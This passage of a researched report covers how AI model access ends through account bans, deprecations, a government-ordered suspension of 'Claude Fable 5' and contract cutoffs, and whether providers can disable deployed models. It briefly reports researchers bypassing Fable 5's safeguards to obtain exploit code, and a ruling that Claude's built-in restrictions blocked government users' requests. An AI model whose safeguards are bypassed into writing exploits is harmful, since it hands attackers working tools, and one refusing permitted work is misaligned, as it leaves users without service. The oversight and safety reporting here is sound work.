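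An account ban withdraws the whole account's permission to use the API. Once the ban has reached all the servers, the provider refuses every key on the account, including any that the provider's staff didn't know about, and the developer can't create a working replacement. Tokens expire, and the backend can't obtain more.

### What leftover credentials can explain

Leftover credentials could probably have kept Kumma running on GPT-4o for only minutes after OpenAI's ban. When a product sends its key with every request, the only delay is the time the revocation takes to spread through the provider's systems. If OpenAI's delay was similar to any of those Leon reports, the bear would have lost access to GPT-4o within about half an hour, regardless of how long FoloToy then took to connect another model.

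A toy built on live voice sessions could have kept working a little longer, up to about an hour and a half in the worked example. Even Microsoft's 28-hour token, the longest-lasting in the table, would have expired long before FoloToy reopened sales ten days after the ban. If Kumma was running on GPT-5 in December 2025 or GPT-5.1 in March 2026, either somebody had granted or renewed its access after the ban, or it was using a route that the ban did not cover.

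A forgotten key can keep access open for months. Rabbit's SendGrid key kept working because nobody had revoked it, and a long-term Bedrock key can last until the expiry date the customer chose. The provider has to find and revoke the key or account as well, rather than wait for access to end.

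## What happens to a product tied to one model version when that version is withdrawn or replaced?

When a provider withdraws a model version, requests to it normally fail, and a product that depends on it stops working until the developer switches to another model. Some cloud platforms move the product to a newer model automatically. In both cases the developer keeps its account and can easily choose another model, though it is harder to find out how the product behaves on the new one.

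### Snapshots and aliases

In each model request, the developer specifies either a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, or an alias, which is a name the provider can redirect to a newer version. Choosing a snapshot is called pinning. Developers pin because they have written and tested their hidden instructions on one version and don't want a toy's behavior to change when they haven't changed anything.

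GPT-4o shows that pinning a product to a dated snapshot can keep it working for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on November 18, 2025, the company announced that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, an undated name for the model, on February 17, 2026. Developers who had pinned a dated snapshot could carry on, although the headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* suggested that developers would lose GPT-4o entirely. Two of those snapshots still work in December 2026, and OpenAI will serve them until January 14, 2027, almost eleven months after the undated name was removed.

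An alias doesn't necessarily move a product to the next model generation. The alias gpt-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026, the same day as the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. By contrast, the aliases "opus" and "sonnet" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, move to newer versions over time, and the version can depend on which company serves the model, according to the documentation quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese article on whether one Claude model had got worse.

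Shutdown notices can confuse even experienced developers. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one complained that a shutdown list included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, so developers couldn't tell whether the model itself would be shut down.

Pinning a product to one model version does not protect it from an account ban. The provider checks the account before running any model and refuses requests from a banned account, whichever version they specify. If FoloToy had pinned Kumma to a GPT-4o snapshot, it would have lost access to that snapshot too.

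The maker's engineers can usually use the error code to distinguish revoked access from a retired model. By web convention, 401 or 403 means the server refuses the caller, while 404 means it can't find what the caller asked for. A request to a retired Claude model returns a 404.

### From release to retirement

A model version starts out active. The provider later announces a retirement date and labels the version deprecated, which means it still works but developers should move off it. After the retirement date, requests for it fail.

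OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*.

Cloud providers can retire a model on a different date from the company that developed it. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, for example, set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they manage. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, gives 14 days' notice and removes the model from its control panel after seven, though it may adjust these periods for OpenAI and Anthropic models. On Microsoft's Azure, standard deployments of GPT-4o were due to retire on March 31, 2026, with automatic upgrades starting on March 9, according to *OpenAI API Changes &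 Updates* from the tracking service Change Radar. Other types of deployment had until October 1.

| Who serves the model | Notice or schedule | What a request gets afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months | An error |
| OpenAI, specialized variants | At least 3 months | An error |
| OpenAI, preview models | Possibly 2 weeks | An error |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days | A 404 error |
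| DigitalOcean | 14 days | A 404 error |
| Azure, standard GPT-4o deployments | Upgrades began 22 days before retirement | An answer from a newer model |

Anthropic now keeps close to its minimum notice period. It has given between 60 and 62 days' notice for every retirement announced since December 2025. For example, it announced Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement on September 30, 2026, and retired the model on November 30, 14 months after the date in the model's name.

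OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and for GPT-5.1, which ends on April 1, 2027. It gave three months' notice for the two GPT-4o snapshots, from October 14, 2026, to January 14, 2027. That is half the period its policy promises for a generally available model, and the published schedule gives no reason for the shorter notice.

A developer who buys access to a model through another company's platform can lose it before the model's own provider withdraws it. *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set May 1 as the end of Claude Opus 4 on Snowflake's data platform, more than six weeks before Anthropic stopped serving the model. Developers with standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure lost the model over nine months before OpenAI's direct customers will.

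A developer who gets an error at least learns that something has changed. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned the automation service's customers that any workflow still using Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 after that date would fail when it ran. An automatic upgrade avoids this failure, but a developer who missed the notice may not realize that a different model is answering. The upgrade is probably better for office software, but for a children's toy, a few days of silence may be safer than conversations with a model that the maker has never tried in it.

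### A bear pinned to GPT-4o this Christmas

Suppose a maker buys everything for its talking bear directly from OpenAI. The bear uses whisper-1 to turn speech into text, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 to write the answers and gpt-4o-mini-tts to speak them. OpenAI's schedule gives these dates:

- **August 26, 2026:** OpenAI gives notice that it will retire whisper-1.
- **October 1:** It gives notice for the voice model.
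- **October 14:** It gives notice for GPT-4o.
- **December 25:** A child unwraps the bear.
- **January 6, 2027:** The voice model shuts down. The backend can still get a written answer, but the bear can't say it.
- **January 14:** GPT-4o shuts down, 20 days after Christmas.
- **February 26:** Whisper-1 shuts down.

If the maker ignores the emails, the bear goes silent on January 6. If the maker then replaces only the voice model, the bear goes silent again on January 14, and if it next replaces only the language model, the bear goes silent a third time on February 26. Replacing a model can also take more than changing its name. For the voice, OpenAI recommends gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, which is built for live spoken conversation, so the maker may have to rewrite part of its backend.

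A maker that had fine-tuned GPT-4o, training its own version on examples of how the bear should talk, would be worse off. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the model they're built on. Existing customers also can't start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform after January 6, so the maker couldn't repeat the training there on a newer model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by negotiating dedicated capacity with its sales team.

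The maker in this example has broken no rule, and it can keep the bear talking if it sees the emailed notice and switches to another model in time. A banned maker gets no such schedule and can't use OpenAI's recommended replacements.

### The same product on a newer model

The published criticism of the Kumma bear mostly concerned GPT-4o's answers, so it no longer described the product on sale by the time GPT-5.1 appeared in the bear's menu.

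Routine retirement of a model creates the same problem without any misconduct. Every toy that still gets GPT-4o directly from OpenAI needs a new model by mid-January. Any safety test done on GPT-4o will then describe an earlier version of the toy, even if the name, box and hidden instructions stay the same.

The newer model may well be safer. OpenAI says it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, and GPT-4o had known faults. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training made it especially prone to flattering people, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions. But the maker can't predict from an average improvement what one particular bear will say, because it wrote the bear's instructions to correct the old model's habits, and the new model has different habits.

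Users notice when a model is replaced. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users objected. According to OpenAI (2026), they wanted more time to move their work across and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. The same change in a toy could make it less flattering, which a child might dislike even if a parent welcomed it.

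These impressions don't measure how two versions respond to identical instructions. PIRG's tests of Kumma on GPT-4o and Mistral Large come closer to doing so. But those models came from different companies, and PIRG didn't set out to measure the difference, so the tests are weak evidence of how much a model differs from its successor.

A replacement model may reject requests that the old one accepted. For example, earlier Claude models let developers set a number called temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any request that sets it to something other than the default, and Anthropic's latest version of the API has dropped the setting. A developer who changes only the model's name could therefore get an error instead of an answer.

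OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both models and compare the results before switching. Which requests are representative depends on the product. Kumma's worst answers came in long conversations, so a maker who tested a new model with 50 single questions could easily miss the failure that got FoloToy banned. A useful comparison would keep the hidden instructions the same and run the same long conversations several times on each model.

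Makers can do this only while both versions are available. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. After January 14, PIRG will be unable to rerun its original Kumma conversations on GPT-4o through OpenAI's standard API.

### The night Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went off

In June 2026 a model became unavailable without a notice period. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

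On Friday, June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its other models remained available.

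Several companies and customers recorded that evening's cut-off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves the notice on Anthropic's status page, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves Amazon's notice. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made the most precise record by writing a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute until it stopped responding.

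| US Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 9:58 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
| 9:59 pm | The next request fails with a 404 error |

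Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and more than an hour after the suspension notice appeared on the status page. Other customers may have lost it earlier or later. In Leon's tests, deleted Google keys stopped working within 23 minutes. Much of the longer delay on June 12 was probably people reading the order, deciding what to do and contacting the cloud platforms, rather than the change spreading between servers. When a provider acts on someone else's instruction, this work adds to the technical delay.

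### What dependent products did

GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, the same day. GitHub (2026) told users that the other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, were "available and unaffected", so Copilot kept working and its customers lost only one option from the model menu.

Products that specified Fable 5 and had no alternative did worse. The web-hosting company Netlify runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to AI models. Netlify confirmed at 4:25 am on June 13 that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). It marked the incident resolved two days later, although Fable 5 didn't return until July.

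Accounts differ on whether products switched models automatically. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that running sessions failed and that new requests "quietly fell back" to Opus 4.8. Willison's script received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, but he would have had to make the change himself. Both accounts can be right, because a plain API request lacks the built-in list of models that some products, including Claude Code, try when the first is unavailable.

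At 10:03 that night, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5, Anthropic's status page showed an increase in errors on the older Opus 4.8, according to IsDown's log. Customers switching from Fable 5 may have overloaded the older model, but the log doesn't include a cause, and Opus 4.8 had similar trouble on June 15 and 16.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the suspension frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries. The model had been available to them for only three days, so few can have depended on it heavily. The same order against a model that products had used for a year would have caused far more damage.

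### Cutting off a model and cutting off a developer

The June withdrawal of Fable 5 closed the routes that a banned developer might try. A second account didn't help because no account could use the model, and going through Amazon didn't help because Anthropic had asked Amazon to cut off every customer. The companies only had to check which model a request was for, not who was behind it. By contrast, enforcing a ban on one toy maker through an intermediary requires someone to identify that toy maker among the intermediary's customers.

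But after a withdrawal, developers can still use the next most capable model, which may be able to do the same thing. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 remained on sale throughout.

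Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that outsiders can't check the government's reasoning either, because the government didn't publish the order. The administration also gives a different account of how the shutdown came about. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and Amodei declined. Still, if Anthropic's tests were sound, the withdrawal removed little of the ability that had prompted it.

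### Back under the same name

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on June 26. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on July 1, after almost 19 days. Anthropic said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft customers would get it back as quickly as possible.

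Developers could again request claude-fable-5 under the same name, but the service behind it had changed. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

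A product pinned to Fable 5 could therefore fail on July 1 at a task it had completed on June 11, or get its answer from a different model, even if its developer changed no code. Pinning fixes the model, but the provider can still change the filters around it, which limits what a developer can conclude from tests on a pinned version. Providers also have a middle option when a product causes problems. They can tighten the safeguards on a model already in use, which affects every product that requests that model.

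## Which products ended when they lost their model, and which switched to another?

Most products in the documented cases survived by switching to another model. Of six that lost a provider's models or received notice that they would, four carried on. Only Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated a US presidential candidate, is known to have ended, but it was already running without its banned model when its developer took it down. Nobody seems to have reported what happened to the sixth, a voice-controlled rifle.

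### Changing supplier, step by step

A developer who switches suppliers first changes three backend settings, which have to match: the web address for requests, the API key and the model name. In *GPT-5.6 models do not work*, a thread on the support forum of the AI coding program Cursor, a customer couldn't get answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The logs showed that the customer had entered the Chinese company Zhipu's address in the OpenAI settings, so every GPT request went to Zhipu and failed.

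Editing the settings takes minutes, but testing the product on the new model takes longer, so OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model. It advises developers to compare the models' response times and costs as well as their answers.

Many of the hidden instructions will carry over to a new model. Cursor's engineers removed about 66% of theirs because newer models from several companies no longer needed them, according to Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes*, which reprints the company's announcements. Other details still depended on the model. For example, the engineers kept the full description of one tool in every request, partly because some models tended to invent calls to it. Cursor can test such changes on part of a large user base and measure the results, which is harder for a toy maker whose users are five years old.

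When a product switches models, it keeps the maker's own filters, which run in the backend, but loses the old provider's safeguards. The maker also needs to retest its filters, because a filter tuned to catch the old model's typical mistakes may miss the new model's.

Delay matters more in a toy than in most software. Suppose a bear takes half a second to recognize a question, one second to get the first sentence of an answer from its model, and half a second to turn that sentence into speech, so the child waits two seconds. If a replacement model takes three seconds to produce the first sentence, the wait doubles to four, and the child may start talking again before the bear answers.

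### What makes a switch easy or hard

Switching is easiest when the backend already has working connections to several suppliers, or when the new supplier accepts requests in the old one's format. FoloToy's software allows for both. In late November 2026, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* listed models from seven outside companies, along with Cursor's own. Some business customers can let Cursor choose a model for each request. Losing one supplier removes some models but doesn't stop the program.

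A fine-tuned model is harder to replace because the trained version stays on the provider's computers, and the developer can take away only the training examples. To switch, the developer has to pay to train another model and test it from scratch. Cursor avoided this problem by building its Composer models on open weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as a cheaper rival to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding.

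Some products also get their voice from the model provider. Cursor's new voice chat, for example, runs on Grok Voice and offers voices called Ara, Eve, Leo, Rex and Sal. A toy built on a similar service would have to change its voice when it changed supplier, which a child would notice even if an adult might not care.

Depending on the best model is more a commercial problem than a technical one. A coding product that loses the strongest model may keep working but still lose its customers, because professional programmers pay for results and can switch to a competing tool within a day. A toy bear that tells bedtime stories can run on a much less capable model, so many models would work.

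### Cursor's November deadline

SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor. It proposed to shut off access on November 12, which would give Cursor 76 days' notice.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It cited a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but said it wouldn't supply new models during the notice period.

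OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it sells Codex, a competing coding tool. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a means of competing. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). Cursor had little protection beyond its contract. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider but don't cover those whose provider cuts them off.

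Other suppliers moved to fill the gap. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs*, a log of changes to the company's documentation, shows that by September 22 Cursor had published pages for five new models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and its own group.

Cursor could also switch to its own models. Its new plans include only those models, and customers pay extra for models from other companies.

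### What happened after November 12

Cursor survived, but it is much less clear that OpenAI's models left it on the planned date. OpenAI had only proposed November 12, and its help page for affected customers promised an official date once the two companies had agreed on one. Truell had said they were talking. Nobody seems to have reported either a final shutoff or a deal to avoid one.

The best evidence is Cursor's price list. A copy from November 23 lists three OpenAI models that customers can choose, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. A copy from November 27, fifteen days after the proposed shutoff, still names OpenAI as a supplier and has three rows of prices that match those models exactly.

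A price list doesn't prove that requests still worked. Cursor had labelled its price for GPT-5.6 Sol as a promotion ending on November 21, but it still listed the same price on November 27, so either the promotion continued or nobody had updated the page. Cursor also notes that a "trusted partner" may host some models, so it could in principle have been getting GPT-5.6 through a cloud platform, though there is no direct evidence that it was.

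OpenAI's refusal to supply new models seems to have taken effect. OpenAI already publishes a guide for developers moving to GPT-6, but Cursor's November 23 model list contains no GPT-6 model. Cursor's customers were therefore falling behind on OpenAI's models, whether or not the older ones still worked. When a provider withholds only its new models, the product doesn't fail suddenly, and its developer has time to replace the old ones.

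### When customers bring their own keys

OpenAI was willing to keep serving Cursor's customers directly. Its help page lists three ways for them to connect: entering their own OpenAI key in Cursor's settings, installing OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor, or using an account with an intermediary such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure.

These routes replace only part of the service. A customer's own key works for chat and for coding agents that run on the customer's computer, but not for autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents or Cursor's command-line program. Cursor's cheapest paid plan, at $8 a month, doesn't allow customers to use their own keys. On team plans, Cursor still charges customers who use their own key $0.25 per million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) for many models, on top of OpenAI's bill.

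Some Cursor customers had found it awkward to use their own OpenAI keys before OpenAI gave notice. One complained in the forum thread *Please describe how OpenAI keys is working* about having to pay both Cursor and OpenAI. Another reported in July 2026, in *This model does not support custom API*, that GPT-5.6 wouldn't work with a personal key. That is a single bug report, and Cursor may have fixed the problem since.

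When customers use their own OpenAI API keys, each is a direct customer of OpenAI, so a ban on the product's developer doesn't end their access. OpenAI wanted that result for Cursor's users, but it would be a gap in a ban imposed for safety. For example, an owner who ran a FoloToy backend at home with a personal OpenAI key could have kept using it after November 2025 unless OpenAI also blocked that person's account.

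### Windsurf and five days' notice

Windsurf, another AI coding program, had much less time to prepare. In early June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models.

Nobody accused Windsurf of harming anyone, but the press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd for his company to sell Claude to OpenAI and that computing capacity was scarce.

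Windsurf kept working, but the service got worse. It bought access to Claude from other companies that host the model, but they couldn't supply enough to meet demand. Windsurf withdrew Claude from free users, let paying customers use their own Anthropic keys and cut the price of using Google's Gemini. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf then fell through, and the AI company Cognition bought it in mid-July and announced that Windsurf's customers would have full access to Claude again. The interruption lasted about six weeks and ended because the owner changed, not because Windsurf had found an equally good model.

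### Three developers cut off for what they built

Project December, a website for creating chatbots, is the oldest of these cases. The game designer Jason Rohrer built it on OpenAI's GPT-3. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that a man had used the site to imitate his dead fiancée, and traffic rose. OpenAI then asked Rohrer to filter and monitor conversations and to stop customers from designing their own bots. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access at the start of September.

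Rohrer kept Project December running on other models, which were clearly weaker than GPT-3 at the time. He treated the change as the end of Samantha, the site's best-known character. But the site kept operating for years after the ban, and The New York Times was still writing about its customers in December 2023. OpenAI's decision removed GPT-3 from the site but imposed none of the safeguards OpenAI had asked for.

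Dean.Bot, a chatbot that let voters talk to an imitation of Dean Phillips, shut down after losing access to its model. The company Delphi built it in January 2024 for We Deserve Better, a political group that supported Phillips, a Democratic congressman running against President Biden. OpenAI, whose rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent, suspended Delphi's account on January 19, four days before the New Hampshire primary.

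By then the bot no longer depended on OpenAI. Matt Krisiloff, a founder of the political group, told The Washington Post that he had asked Delphi the day before to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. The bot stayed online in that form until Delphi took it down in response to the suspension. The ban therefore ended the product by influencing Delphi's decision, even though the bot still had a model to run on.

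It is not known whether the voice-controlled rifle stopped working or switched to another model. A video that spread online in January 2025 showed an engineer known as STS 3D giving spoken orders to a rifle on a motorized mount. OpenAI's Realtime API turned the orders into instructions for aiming and firing. OpenAI told Futurism that it had spotted the violation itself and had already told the developer to stop. Headlines described this as a shutdown, but OpenAI didn't specify in its statement what it had switched off.

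Nobody seems to have published a follow-up on the rifle. The engineer owned the mount, the motors and the software that moved them, and the model turned speech into simple commands. Many other models can do that, including small ones that run on a home computer, so he could probably have rebuilt the system in an afternoon. He may not have wanted to, because the rifle was a personal project with no customers.

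### The six cases compared

| Product | Provider and date | Reason given | Notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project December | OpenAI, September 2021 | Developer refused safety conditions | Dispute over the conditions came first | Moved to other models; still running in 2023 |
| Dean.Bot | OpenAI, January 2024 | Political campaigning and impersonation | None reported | Ran without ChatGPT for about a day, then ended |
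| Voice-controlled rifle | OpenAI, January 2025 | Use of the API with a weapon | None reported | Unknown |
| Windsurf | Anthropic, June 2025 | Expected sale to OpenAI; scarce capacity | Less than 5 days | Used other hosts and models; got Claude back in July |
| Kumma | OpenAI, November 2025 | Breach of rules protecting minors | None reported | Back on sale after about ten days |
| Cursor | OpenAI, proposed for November 2026 | Distrust of the new owner | 76 days | Still running; OpenAI models still listed in late November |

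Project December, Dean.Bot, the rifle and Kumma lost access because of what they did. Windsurf and Cursor lost access, or were due to lose it, because of their actual or expected owners. OpenAI also says its decision on Cursor was about compliance with its terms, but it doesn't allege that Cursor's product hurt anyone, and it helped Cursor's customers keep using its models.

The commercial disputes are still useful for judging safety bans because they show how well a determined company can keep its product running with other suppliers. Windsurf is the closer comparison, since a banned developer also gets little or no warning. Its main difficulty was finding enough capacity for many demanding users, a problem a small toy maker would rarely have.

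These cases are less useful for predicting how other suppliers will behave. Anthropic gained business by helping Cursor, but a provider asked to supply a toy that has just been in the news for talking to children about sex has a reason to refuse. If the likelier date for AFP's report is right, FoloToy still advertised a replacement chatbot within days, so bad publicity doesn't reliably stop a developer from finding another supplier.

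### What predicts an ending

Whether these products ended seems to have depended more on how much their developers stood to gain by continuing than on whether other models could do the job. No developer in these cases is known to have given up for lack of a capable replacement.

Dean.Bot was meant to win votes in a primary four days away, so it had little future in any case. Delphi also sold chatbots to other customers, and if it had defied OpenAI over one bot, it could have lost access that the rest of its business used. FoloToy, by contrast, had toys to sell before Christmas and customers who had already paid. Rohrer had only his own site to protect, and he objected to OpenAI's conditions on principle.

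A product is therefore more likely to end if it serves a single event, makes no money for its developer, or belongs to a company that needs the provider's goodwill for other work. It is more likely to survive if it has paying customers and can run on an ordinary model. Talking toys mostly fit this second description. A product that uses a heavily customised model or a provider's own voice should be harder to save, but none of the six cases is a good test of this.

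Losing any one provider has also become less serious as the alternatives have improved. In 2021 Rohrer had to accept a much weaker model, but by 2026 Cursor could choose from seven outside suppliers and had competitive models of its own. The older cases therefore probably understate how easily a developer could switch today.

Six cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and they aren't a random sample. OpenAI was the provider in five, and all six attracted press coverage, which favours large companies, strange inventions and well-known customers. Bans may end more products than this list suggests, because a small app that closed after losing its API account would probably never have made the news. Coverage also tends to stop soon after the ban, as it did with the rifle, so a product that came back under another name a month later could easily have escaped notice.

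## Which deployments can a provider not switch off?

A provider can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. If the model runs on another company's cloud platform, the provider needs that company to cut off the developer. The provider cannot switch off a model inside a customer's closed network or one that anyone can download, and sometimes nobody else can either.

### Models sold through a cloud platform

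A developer who uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure has an account with Microsoft, pays Microsoft and sends requests to Microsoft's servers. Only Microsoft can suspend that account, so OpenAI would have to rely on its agreement with Microsoft or persuade Microsoft to act.

In July 2024, OpenAI cut off API access for developers in China, but Microsoft kept serving customers there. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported that China had long blocked ChatGPT, but developers there could still build on OpenAI's API until July 9. A Microsoft spokesperson said that eligible customers in China still had access through models running in other regions, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. Microsoft gave a similar answer about Hong Kong in the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*,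 adding that OpenAI "makes its own decisions".

The day after OpenAI announced the block, Microsoft China used its official account on the messaging service WeChat to encourage developers to switch from OpenAI to Azure, according to *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure* in Tom's Hardware.

Months later, Microsoft closed the Azure OpenAI subscriptions of individuals in mainland China, and only business customers kept access. Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, attributes the closures to local regulation, not to OpenAI's block.

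The China episode is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a banned toy maker, because OpenAI was excluding a whole country where Microsoft had many respectable customers to keep. A toy maker is one small customer.

What happens under today's terms is harder to establish, because cloud companies and model owners keep much of their agreements confidential. In June 2026, Amazon revoked Claude Fable 5 for every customer when Anthropic asked it to, so a platform will withdraw a whole model at its owner's request, at least when a government order is behind the request. There seems to be no public example of a platform removing just one customer at a model owner's request.

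OpenAI's treatment of Cursor suggests that ending direct supply doesn't automatically end access through cloud platforms. OpenAI itself recommended that Cursor's users keep using its models through Amazon Bedrock and Azure accounts.

Model owners can also set rules for customers who reach their models through a platform. For example, the platforms that supplied Claude to the US military had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. An owner's contract may also require a platform to get approval before serving certain customers. These terms give the owner grounds to demand that the platform act against a customer, but the platform still has to carry out the demand. If FoloToy was reaching GPT-5 through Azure, OpenAI's ban would not have ended that access until Microsoft closed the account too.

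### Models inside a customer's closed systems

The best evidence about isolated installations comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. The military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to replace these prohibitions with a clause allowing all lawful uses. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

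Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a government memorandum that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or change its behaviour, during military operations. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors.

Anthropic replied that it had no such power. In a court filing that April, it said it had no visibility into its technology, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Judge Rita Lin accepted this account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated August 27. She found that:

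- Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or a main contractor, and its part in the deployment ends there.
- It cannot see what the Department asks Claude.
- It cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the model doesn't change by itself.
- It cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one to replace it, which the Department and outside cloud companies test before approving it.
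- Its usage policy for the military is purely a contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that assigns risk scores to requests. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

The evidence for these findings came from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that it had no hidden control. The government had an equally strong interest in proving Anthropic wrong, but it offered no evidence that Anthropic had a technical means of interfering. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors.

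Anthropic then lost a parallel case over a second designation under a different law. Before the hearing, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He was more concerned that the model was unpredictable and that the military would soon need a newer one.

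The court ruled for the government by two votes to one on September 25. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes every new version through training and that the Department can't go on using AI "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

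The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed about the law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that she thought Congress had meant to guard against deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a trade group, had supported Anthropic in court. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

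The two rulings conflict on the law but are consistent about the technology. Anthropic has no control over the copy it has already delivered, but it decides how the next one will behave and whether to supply it. This may give it considerable leverage, more than a supplier would have in most fields, because an AI model can fall well behind within a year.

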